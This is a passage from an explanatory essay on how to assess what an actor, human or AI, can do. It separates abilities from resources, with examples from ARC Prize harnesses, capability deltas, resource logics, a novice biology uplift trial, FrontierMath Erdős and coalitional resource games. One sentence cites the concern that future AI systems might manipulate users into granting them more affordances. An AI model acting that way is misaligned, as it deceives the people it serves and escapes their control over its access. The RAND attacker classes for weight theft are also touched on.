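So Astra seems to have the ability to play these games, but it probably needs somewhere to keep its reasoning to use that ability fully. OpenAI was diagnosing Sol, though, so its explanation may not account for all of Astra's gap. One odd result in the table does fit that explanation. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because it had no hidden reasoning to lose, but this is only a guess.

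We can't divide the 99.9% score into a share for the model and a share for the harness, but we can measure the effect of changing one while the other stays the same. In the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Keeping Astra and replacing the harness raised it to 98.6% at the same effort. The Next Web notes that the comparison most people saw after the launch was 7.8% against 99.9%, which changes both the model and the harness.

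### Notebooks, hired skills and home-made tools

Written knowledge can look like an ability. Suppose the hospital's records were forms that used only sixty Tamil terms, and Ben wrote Ana a glossary. She could then understand the records without being able to read Tamil in general. The glossary is a resource, because Ben can take it back and anyone can copy it. If Ana learned the sixty terms by heart, the same knowledge would become an ability.

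In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company's recipe for training an AI model may exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads at the same time. A thief can copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer to talk. But the recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without these might still sell it. Written knowledge reduces the skill an action requires but seldom eliminates the need for it.

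When an actor pays for a skill, whether the skill counts as its own depends on what it bought. Tamil lessons would give Ana an ability of her own. If she pays Ben to read the records, the ability is still his and he can quit, so the assessment should count him as another actor. The assessor also has to avoid counting the money twice, because Ana can't spend what she paid Ben on processor-hours. For an AI model, further training is like taking lessons, and paying for a translation service is like hiring Ben.

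An actor can also use skill to obtain resources. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols. These programs are resources, since a tester could delete them, but Astra could presumably write them again. An assessor should therefore record that Astra needed programming ability and a place to run code to make them. Listing the programs as supplied by the tester would understate what Astra can do.

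The same reasoning applies to a password that an actor can persuade a clerk to reveal. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate their users into granting them more affordances. Whether such a resource counts depends on the deadline in the stated action. An actor that starts without the password is still capable of the action if it can get the password and finish within the 24 hours. Sharkey and colleagues' concept of reachable capabilities has no deadline, so it also counts resources that would come too late for the hospital.

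### Why the boundary depends on the purpose

So far we have chosen to treat the bare model as the actor. Sharkey and colleagues instead assess AI *systems*, which include system prompts and searchable databases as well as the weights, because these additions can change what is safe to release. For example, a model might not know how to attack computers, but the system might be able to do it if its system prompt contained the documentation for attack software.

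In general, whatever stays the same across the options in a decision is part of the actor, and whatever the decision could change is a resource. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights should treat only the weights as the actor and assume that other people will add the best harness they can find. A customer who buys a finished assistant can treat the weights, harness and skill files as one actor, because they arrive together. If the customer then considers giving the assistant web access, the assistant is the actor and the web access is a resource. The weights can also be a resource, as they are for someone who steals them.

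ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses for this reason. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Someone choosing a model for their own software would learn more from the Standard score, unless that software retains reasoning as OpenAI's does.

Sometimes an assessor can leave abilities and resources mixed together. The American research organisation RAND (2024) divided the operations that might steal a model's weights into five classes, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes for the theft of research secrets. Each definition is an upper limit on what the operation has to work with:

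| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited professional expertise in information security | several days | $1,000 | none |
| OC2 | one person, broadly capable in information security | several weeks | $10,000 | personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals in information security | several months | $1 million | major infrastructure for cyberattacks |
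| OC4 | 100 people with experience in a variety of relevant professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and access to state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | $1 billion | state-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND describes the classes as thresholds on a continuum, and each class includes the capacities of those below it. OC3 also includes insiders, such as disgruntled employees, who have far less money and expertise than the ten professionals but already have access to sensitive parts of the organisation. RAND groups the two together because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

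A single scale works for a company deciding how much protection to buy, but not for an investigator trying to stop a particular attack. Freezing a bank account may stop ten hired professionals and do nothing about an employee who already has a key.

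## Checking whether the abilities and resources suffice for the action

Once abilities and resources are listed separately, an assessor can compare each item with what the action needs. The simplest way is to subtract what the agent has from what the action needs. Engineers who design robots to assist human workers have developed this method in some detail, because the robot has to make up for whatever the worker lacks.

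### Capability deltas

Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, build on IMBA, a German method for matching people with disabilities to jobs. An IMBA assessor scores a person from 0 to 5 on a long list of elementary capabilities, such as reaching forward or gripping something between finger and thumb. The assessor then scores the job's requirements on the same list. A *capability delta* is the requirement minus the person's score. In the notation introduced for the baker's skill and flour, it is

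$$\delta_k = n_k - h_k .$$

A positive delta is a shortfall and a negative one is a reserve. The actor passes the check if no delta is positive. For the hospital summary, the deltas are:

| | Statistics | Reads Tamil | Archive access | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Ben** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Cy** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every row has a positive number, so all three people fail. The numbers in a row have no common unit, and even the steps within a single IMBA column may differ in size. The scores sort real quantities into categories, and the scale may be linear or quadratic, so going from 2 to 3 in lifting may not take as many extra kilos as going from 3 to 4.

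Mandischer and colleagues also calculate deltas for a human and a robot together. Their forces add up when they lift a box, but their arm lengths do not add up when they reach for a shelf, and the robot has to be able to reach the shelf by itself.

In their scheme, a person who lacks the resources to use a capability does not have it. For example, a driver may know how to swerve around a slowing car but have too little time to do it. "Resources" here include limbs, stamina, room to move, time and even social pressure. Treating any such lack as a missing capability is convenient for a robot that only has to decide how much to help. An employer would want to distinguish the causes, because a low score for reaching does not show whether the worker needs physiotherapy or a lower shelf.

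### When one ability makes up for another

Mandischer and colleagues tried out their ideas with one paraplegic participant, who had to fetch a part from the far edge of his reach and screw it onto another part. He could hardly move his trunk, so a comparison of scores would have shown a shortfall. He got the part anyway by stretching and propping himself up on his other arm. But he couldn't attach it, because he couldn't pinch the screw firmly enough to put it in the hole.

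The robot then helped with both jobs. When it put the part within easy reach, he disliked the help because it made the task too easy. When it put the screw in the hole and left him to drive it in, he found the work fulfilling. A trial with one person can't show how often people make up for a shortfall in this way, but it shows that the subtraction can rule out someone who is able to do the job.

The follow-up paper, *Conjugated Capabilities* (Mandischer, Füller and colleagues, 2025), calls the item-by-item comparison conservative for this reason. A robot that relies on it takes over work that the person could still do. Two capabilities are *conjugated* if effort can shift from one to the other, as when someone with a short reach bends forward. To look for such pairs, Mandischer and colleagues examined the IMBA profiles of 476 rehabilitation patients and found that most of the scores rise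 and fall together. This is weak evidence of substitution, as they more or less concede, because one illness can lower two scores even when neither ability can replace the other.

The check is easy to repair if the assessor writes a separate list of requirements for each method of doing the job. The actor passes if there is some method $m$ such that

$$h_k \ge n_k^{(m)} \quad \text{for every } k .$$

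Suppose that fetching a part requires an arm score of 4 if the worker sits upright, or an arm score of 3 and a trunk score of 2 if he leans forward. A worker with an arm score of 3 and a trunk score of 2 can't fetch the part sitting upright but can do it by leaning forward. The actor must still meet every requirement of at least one method, so a large amount of a resource, such as 50 kilos of flour, can't make up for a missing ability, such as baking skill.

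But even a complete set of lists describes only the situation before the work begins. An actor uses up some things and acquires others while working, so we need something closer to a proof to track these changes.

### The Logic of Resources and Capabilities

Bílková and colleagues, whose two graders appeared earlier, built their logic from three kinds of formula:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha \rhd A$ | whenever the agent has resource $\alpha$, it can use $\alpha$ to bring about $A$ |
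| $\blacklozenge\alpha$ | the agent has $\alpha$ |
| $\Diamond A$ | the agent can bring about $A$ |

The diamond in $\Diamond A$ stood for "it is possible that" in Kenny's laws, but here it stands for what a particular agent can do. One axiom joins the three formulas:

$$\blacklozenge\alpha \,\wedge\, \alpha \rhd A \;\to\; \Diamond A .$$

If the baker has flour, and she can turn flour into bread, then she can bring about bread. The axiom holds in only one direction. Someone who can bring about bread need not have flour, because she might have the money to buy a loaf.

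The word "whenever" makes $\alpha \rhd A$ a strong claim. Because the power can go out, "flour $\rhd$ bread" is false unless the assessor adds electricity to the resources on the left or assumes that the power stays on.

A dot joins resources that an agent puts together, so $\alpha\cdot\beta$ might be flour and water. Bílková and colleagues assume that the combination is at least as powerful as either part. This is true of anything one can count, since two 50-euro notes will buy whatever one of them would. They acknowledge that it is false of many chemical reactions. It also seems false of one of their examples, making dough from flour and water, because an agent can drink the water but not the dough. The logic is safest for resources that stay separate until the agent needs them.

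Two units of a resource are not the same as one. Suppose that 5 kilos of flour will make ten loaves, and that 5 kilos will also make a hundred rolls. Both claims are true of a baker with one 5-kilo bag, but she can't make the loaves and the rolls. For this reason the logic leaves out the principle

$$\alpha \rhd A \,\wedge\, \alpha \rhd B \;\to\; \alpha \rhd (A \wedge B),$$

which would require a second copy of $\alpha$. Bílková and colleagues suggest a version that applies more widely, with $\alpha\cdot\alpha$ on the right in place of $\alpha$. With two bags, the baker can make both.

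The mistake is easy to make when different people assess different actions. Suppose the hospital also wants a report on waiting times, which also takes 8 processor-hours. Someone with 8 processor-hours has a delta of zero for both the summary and the report, yet has enough for only one of them. A single copy of the patient records would do for both, however, because reading the records does not use them up.

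Timing matters as well as quantity. The logic contains the axiom

$$\alpha \rhd (\beta \rhd A) \;\to\; \alpha\cdot\beta \rhd A .$$

The left-hand side means that by using $\alpha$ the agent can reach a position where $\beta$ is enough for $A$. An agent with both resources can therefore achieve $A$ by using $\alpha$ and then $\beta$. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a furnace reaches a certain temperature only if a critical mass of fuel burns at once. Burning half the fuel and then the other half may never get it that hot, presumably because the heat from the first half escapes before the second half has burned.

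Computing time has the same complication. Eight processors running for one hour and one processor running for eight hours both use 8 processor-hours. A calculation that has to keep a data set in the memory of eight machines at once needs the eight processors running together. The hospital's 200 records are small enough to process in batches, so 8 processor-hours are enough either way.

### The crow and the two sticks

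Bílková and colleagues apply the logic to an adapted version of a test that a crow took in a BBC documentary. Food lies deep in a narrow box, where the crow can't reach it with its beak or with the short stick it has. Two stones lie in two cages, and a long stick lies in a transparent box that releases it once the box holds the weight of two stones. Earlier tests have shown that the crow can get a stone out of a cage with the short stick, get the long stick by dropping stones into the box, and get the food with the long stick.

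A simple comparison would fail the crow. Reaching the food takes a long stick, and the crow doesn't have one. The logic can show that it is able to get one. Let $\sigma$ be the short stick, $\rho$ a stone, $\lambda$ the long stick and $\varphi$ the food. Between two resources, the triangle means that the agent can get the one on the right by using the one on the left. The assumptions are then

$$\blacklozenge\sigma, \qquad \sigma \rhd \rho, \qquad \rho\cdot\rho \rhd \lambda, \qquad \lambda \rhd \varphi .$$

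The proof goes as follows:

1. If one stick gets one stone, two sticks get two stones. The crow can use its stick again, so one stick is as good as two. Therefore $\sigma \rhd \rho\cdot\rho$.
2. Two stones get the long stick. Therefore $\sigma \rhd \lambda$.
3. The long stick gets the food. Therefore $\sigma \rhd \varphi$.
4. The crow has the short stick. By the axiom that joins the three formulas, it can bring about a state in which it has the food, or $\Diamond\blacklozenge\varphi$.

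If the short stick snapped after the first stone, the proof would fail at step 1, because the crow would have only one stone and the box needs two.

Steps 2 and 3 use a transitivity rule, under which an agent that can get $\beta$ from $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ from $\beta$ can also get $\gamma$ from $\alpha$. The basic logic lacks this rule, so Bílková and colleagues add it for this crow. They call the crow's achievement remarkable because one can't expect the rule to hold for every agent. Another crow might manage each step when someone sets it up but never think of fetching stones to get a stick.

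So we can't use the proof to predict whether an untested crow will get the food, but it shows what the assessor would have to assume. Anyone who tests an actor on the parts of a job and concludes that it can do the whole job makes the same assumption, usually without writing it down.

### Luck and unreliable steps

The logic also contains the disjunction principle that Kenny rejected with his pack of cards:

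$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \;\leftrightarrow\; \Diamond A \lor \Diamond B .$$

If $\alpha$ is the pack, $\alpha \rhd (\text{red} \lor \text{black})$ does not imply $\alpha \rhd \text{red}$ or $\alpha \rhd \text{black}$ in the basic logic. But once Kenny has the pack, the joining axiom gives $\Diamond(\text{red} \lor \text{black})$, and the disjunction principle then gives $\Diamond\text{red} \lor \Diamond\text{black}$, which is the conclusion he objected to.

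The principle causes no error in the bakery example. If the baker can make loaves or rolls, she decides which, so she can make at least one of them. The logic suits steps whose results the actor controls, but an assessor should not use it where chance determines the outcome.

Steps that depend partly on skill and partly on chance fall in between, and the logic has no probabilities to describe them. The crow has to fetch two stones, release the long stick and reach the food. Suppose it gets one try at each of the four steps and succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets the food in $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of its attempts. The whole sequence would fail the hospital's 80% standard even though each step would pass it.

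### Conversion

The formula $\alpha \rhd A$ leaves open why one agent can do something with $\alpha$ and another can't. The economist Amartya Sen made this question central to his capability approach, a theory of how well people's lives are going. Two people with identical possessions may be able to do very different things with them. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, write a version of Sen's model as

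$$\vec b = f(\vec x;\, \vec s, \vec c) .$$

Here $\vec x$ is a list of the resources a person has, $\vec c$ describes her personal characteristics, and $f$ is one way of using the resources. The result, $\vec b$, is a list of what she then does and is. London and Heidari added $\vec s$, the conditions of the society she lives in, to Sen's formula.

A two-storey house provides safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but it becomes less safe if her legs weaken with age. Reading a library book takes eyesight, knowledge of the language and its alphabet, a way of getting to the library, and a society that has libraries and lets the reader use them. Donating more books helps only if a shortage of books is what prevents people from reading.

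At the moment of choosing, a person can choose among the resources within her reach and among ways of using them. Her characteristics and her society are fixed, although practice may change the former over months or years. If $\mathcal X$ is the set of resource lists within her reach and $F$ the set of uses open to her, the results she could achieve are

$$Q = \{\, f(\vec x;\, \vec s, \vec c) \;:\; \vec x \in \mathcal X,\ f \in F \,\} .$$

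(London and Heidari restrict the set further, to results that could matter to some plausible plan of life.) A person is capable of a stated result if at least one $\vec b$ in $Q$ contains it. The definition also handles the loaves and rolls, because each $\vec b$ comes from a single choice of resources and how to use them. With one bag of flour, some lists contain the loaves and others contain the rolls, but no list contains all of both.

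In the hospital example, the requirement of 8 processor-hours is based on someone as good at statistics as Ana writing the program. A beginner's program might unnecessarily compare every record with every other and need 20. The amount of a resource that an action needs therefore depends on the ability of whoever uses it, so an assessor has to decide how skilled that person is before filling in the row of requirements.

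### Novices with a laboratory and a language model

London and Heidari count AI systems as resources, along with information about how to use them. A language model is unusual among resources because it can explain how to use the others. It might therefore make up for missing skill, and a randomised trial has tested whether it does.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together modelled *reverse genetics*, the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Apart from safety training, nobody showed them how to do anything, and they had to pick the right materials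 from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Four participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without them (6.6%).

The results from both groups are good evidence that resources alone aren't enough. Everyone had the equipment, the materials, the internet and up to 39 four-hour sessions, but only 9 of the 153 finished. The trial had no group of trained biologists, so we can't tell how many of the others failed because they lacked skill and how many because they lacked time. Twenty-five of those who didn't finish left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as failures.

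The comparison between the groups is much less informative, because so few people finished. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models. At the rates they observed, 5.2% and 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless.

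After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models may therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it, but a fivefold improvement looks very unlikely. The estimate applies to a single task, and cubing it would not give the effect on the sequence of three core tasks, which the same statistical model puts at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

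People with language models did get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language-model group than of the internet group completed the step. The benefit seems to have depended on the task. In cell culture, where the models gave usable step-by-step instructions, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In DNA assembly, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Their users placed their first orders sooner than the internet group did, but were about as likely to order the right materials.

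As with the Portuguese translator, someone who can't tell good advice from bad gets less out of an adviser, and a novice usually can't tell. The participants who used the models most were no more successful at cell culture than those who used them least. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or what a healthy cell looks like, better from a demonstration than from text.

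The trial can't settle what novices could do today. Its models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users are likely to improve. The trial also made some things easier by providing a ready, stocked laboratory and having participants do the tasks separately, without joining them into one project. Even the nine who finished would still have to put the steps together, the same problem the crow faced.

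### More of the same resource

Giving an actor more of a resource it already has, rather than a new kind as in the laboratory trial, can also turn failure into success. An unusually well-documented case comes from mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, worked with the mathematician Thomas Bloom to assemble 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how five AI models did on them. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

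Writing in Lean takes a separate ability and can use up much of the budget. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem filled 18 pages, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. A model might therefore find a correct argument and still fail because it lacks the budget to write it in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. They all had the same tools and nominal budget, so the difference probably lies in the models' abilities. Two is a small number, but all ten of Astra's attempts at those two problems, including later ones, succeeded, while the other models tried each problem only once and failed.

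The best evidence about quantity comes from a pricing error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued until they had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less. In the same run, Astra solved two problems within $300 per attempt and three within about $550, the third at a cost of $405.

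Nearly doubling the budget added one solution. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the running total of spending shown to Astra was wrong. When Astra had used up its $300, the display still showed about $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model shown the correct total might have paced itself differently.

They also let Astra make many further attempts, often with more money. Across all its attempts it solved five problems:

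| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the benchmark run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch AI stresses that budget size, agent setup and number of tries all varied, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Still, every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so a larger budget per attempt probably mattered.

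For most of the other problems, more money made no difference. Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 of them and solved none. That is reasonable evidence that Astra couldn't solve them with budgets of this size, but it doesn't follow that no AI could. According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Since only 12 of the 68 problems are outside the 56 that Astra failed to solve, at least five of the 17 must be among those 56.

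Problem 571 shows how the amount of a resource interacts with the standard of success. Astra solved it in one attempt out of three, far below an 80% standard. But suppose that its chance really is one in three each time and that the attempts are independent. Then the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 80\% .$$

With enough money for four attempts, Astra would just meet the standard. Three attempts are far too few to estimate its chance of success confidently, but the principle holds for any actor that sometimes succeeds and can afford to try again.

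Repeated attempts work so well here because Lean identifies the successful one with almost no extra work. Repeating the hospital's analysis would help less, because each run would use another 8 processor-hours, and if two runs gave different results, someone would have to check the Tamil records to find out which was right.

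## Adding up the resources of several actors

The hospital's summary needs 8 processor-hours. Ana has 5 and Ben has 4, so together they have enough computing time, but they still have no access to the archive. Adding up what a coalition's members hold and comparing the totals with the requirements treats the coalition as one large actor. This method works well for processor-hours but badly for access rights. Wooldridge and Dunne (2006), in *On the computational complexity of coalitional resource games*, built a mathematical model on the idea of adding up members' resources.

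### Coalitional resource games

A *coalitional resource game* is a game only in the mathematician's sense, a situation in which several actors make choices. It consists of:

- a set of actors
- a set of goals, and for each actor, the goals it would be satisfied with
- a set of resource types
- an *endowment* $\mathrm{en}(i,r)$, the amount of resource $r$ that actor $i$ holds at the start
- a *requirement* $\mathrm{req}(g,r)$, the amount of resource $r$ that goal $g$ uses

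All amounts are whole numbers, and none is negative. A set of goals $H$ is *feasible* for a coalition $C$ if

$$\sum_{g\in H}\mathrm{req}(g,r)\;\le\;\sum_{i\in C}\mathrm{en}(i,r)\quad\text{for every } r .$$

This is the same item-by-item check as for a single actor, with totals on both sides.

The model covers only resources, so Ana's statistics and Ben's Tamil don't appear in it. The totals for the hospital are:

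| Coalition | Processor-hours | Access rights | Enough for the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The summary needs* | 8 | 1 | |
| Ana and Ben | 9 | 0 | no, they have no access |
| Ana and Cy | 7 | 1 | no, they are 1 hour short |
| Ben and Cy | 6 | 1 | no, they are 2 hours short |
| Ana, Ben and Cy | 11 | 1 | yes |

In terms of resources, the minimal coalition is therefore all three. Together they have 3 hours more than the 8 they need, but the coalition still needs each of them. Ana and Ben could do without Cy's 2 hours but not without his access. If Ana had 6 hours, she and Cy would have exactly the 8 hours needed for the summary, and they would no longer need Ben's.

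### What a coalition can do and what its members want

Wooldridge and Dunne also wanted to know which coalitions would suit their members, so they added a second condition, that every member gets at least one goal it wants. A coalition is *successful* if some set of goals is feasible for it and meets this condition.

An example of theirs, which Troquard (2018) reproduces in *Rich Coalitional Resource Games*, shows how far apart the two conditions can be. It has two resources, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and two goals, $g_1$ and $g_2$:

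| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 has | 2 | 0 | $g_1$ |
| Actor 2 has | 0 | 1 | $g_2$ |
| Actor 3 has | 1 | 2 | $g_1$ or $g_2$ |
| Goal $g_1$ needs | 3 | 2 | |
| Goal $g_2$ needs | 2 | 1 | |

Actors 1 and 2 together have exactly enough resources to achieve $g_2$, but they are not a successful coalition because actor 1 wants only $g_1$. If someone outside the group persuaded actor 1 to help, the pair could achieve $g_2$ without more resources.

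Actors 1 and 3 have exactly enough for $g_1$, which both of them want, so they are successful. If actor 2 joins, the three must achieve both goals to satisfy everyone. That takes 5 units of $r_1$, but they have 3, so the larger coalition is unsuccessful, although it has more resources and could still achieve $g_1$.

Only feasibility concerns capability. Nobody's endowment is negative in this model, so adding a member can never make a feasible goal infeasible. It can easily end a coalition's success, though, because the newcomer brings wishes as well as resources. If Ben would rather go home, the hospital may not get its summary, even though he, Ana and Cy still have the resources for it. In this literature, a coalition that is not "successful", or not "winning" in Troquard's terms, may lack the means or may include someone who doesn't want the result, so readers need to check which is the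 case.

### The access right that the model spends twice

Suppose the hospital also wants a list of patients who are overdue for a check-up, which takes 3 processor-hours and access to the archive. The requirements for both goals are:

| | Processor-hours | Access rights |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 8 | 1 |
| List | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 11 | 2 |
| *Ana, Ben and Cy have* | 11 | 1 |

There are exactly enough hours for both goals, but the model still treats the pair as infeasible because it requires two access rights and Cy has only one. This is wrong, since Cy can use the same login for both goals, just as the crow could use its stick for both stones. Wooldridge and Dunne's model adds up every requirement in the same way, which is right only for resources that actors use up, such as hours.

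For a reusable resource, the assessor can replace the sum with the largest single requirement:

$$\max_{g\in H}\mathrm{req}(g,r)\;\le\;\sum_{i\in C}\mathrm{en}(i,r).$$

Each goal needs one access right and Cy has one, so both goals pass. This assumes that Cy can use it for one goal and then the other before the deadline. If each goal took 15 hours in the archive, Cy would need 30 hours but has only 24. The assessor should then list Cy's archive time as a separate resource and add it up like the processor-hours.

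Another repair keeps the original formula and gives Cy as many access rights as there are goals. Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat (2011) use the same method in *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games*, where a proof requires an extra resource that never runs out. This repair works for a right that one person either has or lacks, but it fails if the archive opens only when two people use their keys together. With two goals, Cy would have two keys in the model and could open the archive alone.

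A third option is to treat the summary and the list as one goal that needs 11 hours and one access right. This works for two goals, but ten goals have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and each combination would need its own entry.

Addition can also make a coalition look more capable than it is. Suppose Ana has copies of records 1 to 120 and Ben has copies of records 1 to 100. Adding their counts gives 220, but they have only 120 different records between them. Treating each record as a separate resource solves this. Similarly, if Ana's 5 hours and Ben's 4 came out of one departmental allowance of 5 hours, they would have 5 hours together, not 9.

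Even when nothing is counted twice, the amounts may not combine, as with the arm lengths of a human and a robot. The model assumes that any member's units can go towards any goal with no overhead. The hospital's 11 hours are spread over three accounts, which is fine for records processed in batches but would not work for a program that had to run for 8 hours on one account.

### Resources that turn into other resources

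In Wooldridge and Dunne's model, agents use resources to achieve goals in a single step, so they can't use one resource to make another and then use that. Troquard removes this restriction by writing resources and goals as formulas of *linear logic*, in which using a premise uses it up. "I have a dollar" therefore doesn't imply "I have a dollar and I have a dollar", whereas in ordinary logic it does.

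The main connectives are:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A\otimes B$ | an $A$ and a $B$ together |
| $A\multimap B$ | the means to turn an $A$ into a $B$ |
| $A\,\&\,B$ | an $A$ or a $B$, and the holder chooses which |
| $A\oplus B$ | an $A$ or a $B$, and the holder doesn't choose |

A restaurant that serves fish or meat for ten dollars offers fish $\&$ meat, since the customer decides. A gambler who stakes a dollar gets two dollars $\oplus$ nothing, since the gambler can't choose the outcome. Kenny's example of the pack of cards needs this distinction between two kinds of "or", because someone who draws from a face-down pack gets a red card $\oplus$ a black one.

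A set of goals is feasible for a coalition if one can prove the goals from a selection of the formulas its members hold. Troquard's example is a breakfast. Player 1 has an egg and the capacity to turn an egg into an omelette, and wants bacon. Player 2 has bacon and would be happy with bacon or an egg. Player 3 has an egg and wants an omelette, but can't make one. All three can have what they want if player 2 gives the bacon to player 1, player 1 gives an egg to player 2, and player 1's capacity is used to turn player 3's egg into an omelette. A list of the food they start with would not include the omelette.

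Troquard also gives a way to translate any coalitional resource game into this form, and shows that each coalition can achieve exactly the same sets of goals after the translation as before. Unfortunately, that means the translation preserves the mistake about access. Let $h$ be a processor-hour, $a$ the access right, $s$ the summary and $l$ the list, and write $h^8$ for eight copies of $h$ joined by $\otimes$. The translated requirements are

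$$h^{8}\otimes a\multimap s,\qquad h^{3}\otimes a\multimap l .$$

Producing the summary uses up $a$, so nothing is left with which to open the archive for the list. But linear logic also allows a version that hands the access right back:

$$h^{8}\otimes a\multimap s\otimes a,\qquad h^{3}\otimes a\multimap l\otimes a .$$

The coalition starts with eleven copies of $h$ and one $a$. Making the summary leaves $s$, $a$ and three copies of $h$. Making the list then leaves $s$, $l$ and $a$, so the coalition achieves both goals.

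The leftover $a$ causes a small difficulty. Strict linear logic doesn't allow resources to be discarded, so a proof of "$s$ and $l$ and $a$" is not a proof of "$s$ and $l$". Troquard also considers *affine* logic, which allows discarding, and the proof works there. Linear logic makes the mistake avoidable, but the assessor still has to know which resources remain after use and write the formulas accordingly.

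The same goes for skills. The capacity to turn an egg into an omelette is itself a formula, and a proof can use each copy of it only once. If player 1 had two eggs and one copy of the capacity, the model would allow only one omelette, even though a real cook keeps the skill after using it. The assessor therefore has to supply a copy for every omelette player 1 might make.

### Tasks that actors can partly complete

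In the models above, a coalition either achieves a goal or doesn't. *Resource Task Games* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2025) replaces goals with tasks that actors can complete to different degrees. Each task has a function that takes the total amount of each resource the actors assign to it and returns a number for how well the task turns out. Resource amounts can also be fractions.

The summary's 8 hours for 200 records come to 25 records per hour. With $h$ hours and $a$ access rights, the task function is

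$$t(h,a)=\begin{cases}\min(200,\,25h) & \text{if } a\ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } a=0.\end{cases}$$

Ana and Cy have resources for 175 records, Ben and Cy for 150, and Ana and Ben for none. These amounts are more informative than a report that all three pairs fail. For example, if the hospital would accept a summary of 150 records, either pair that includes Cy would have enough resources.

In an example from Newman and colleagues, three power plants can supply 40, 60 and 100 gigawatt-hours to a company that pays for at most 100 at once. The third plant can sell the full 100 alone, and the first two can sell it together. Both are minimal coalitions for the same action, so finding one minimal coalition doesn't rule out others.

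Each actor in these games also has a value function, which describes how much it likes the outcome, and a cost function, which describes how much it minds spending its resources. Because both functions concern willingness, an assessor of capability can ignore them.

The mistake about access remains in Resource Task Games. An actor cannot assign more than its endowment across all tasks, so Cy has to assign his one right to either the summary or the list. Because a task function can take any form, the assessor could define a single task whose result is 2 if the coalition produces both documents, but this is the same as the combined goal.

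These games also don't handle amounts that can't be combined. The function depends only on the total of each resource, so 8 hours on one account and 8 hours spread over three accounts give the same result. An assessor who knows the difference matters would have to list each account as a separate resource.

### Which questions are hard to compute

Checking whether a given coalition has enough resources for a given action is easy. For each resource, it takes one addition per member and one comparison with the amount required. A thousand members and a hundred resources need only about 100,000 additions, which a computer does almost instantly.

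The difficulties start when someone has to search for suitable goals or members. Wooldridge and Dunne list nine problems about these games in *On the Representation and Complexity of Cooperative Games*. Only one, whether a set of goals is achievable, has a known method whose running time grows modestly with the size of the game. The others are *NP-complete* or of related kinds. A computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem if given the right evidence, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

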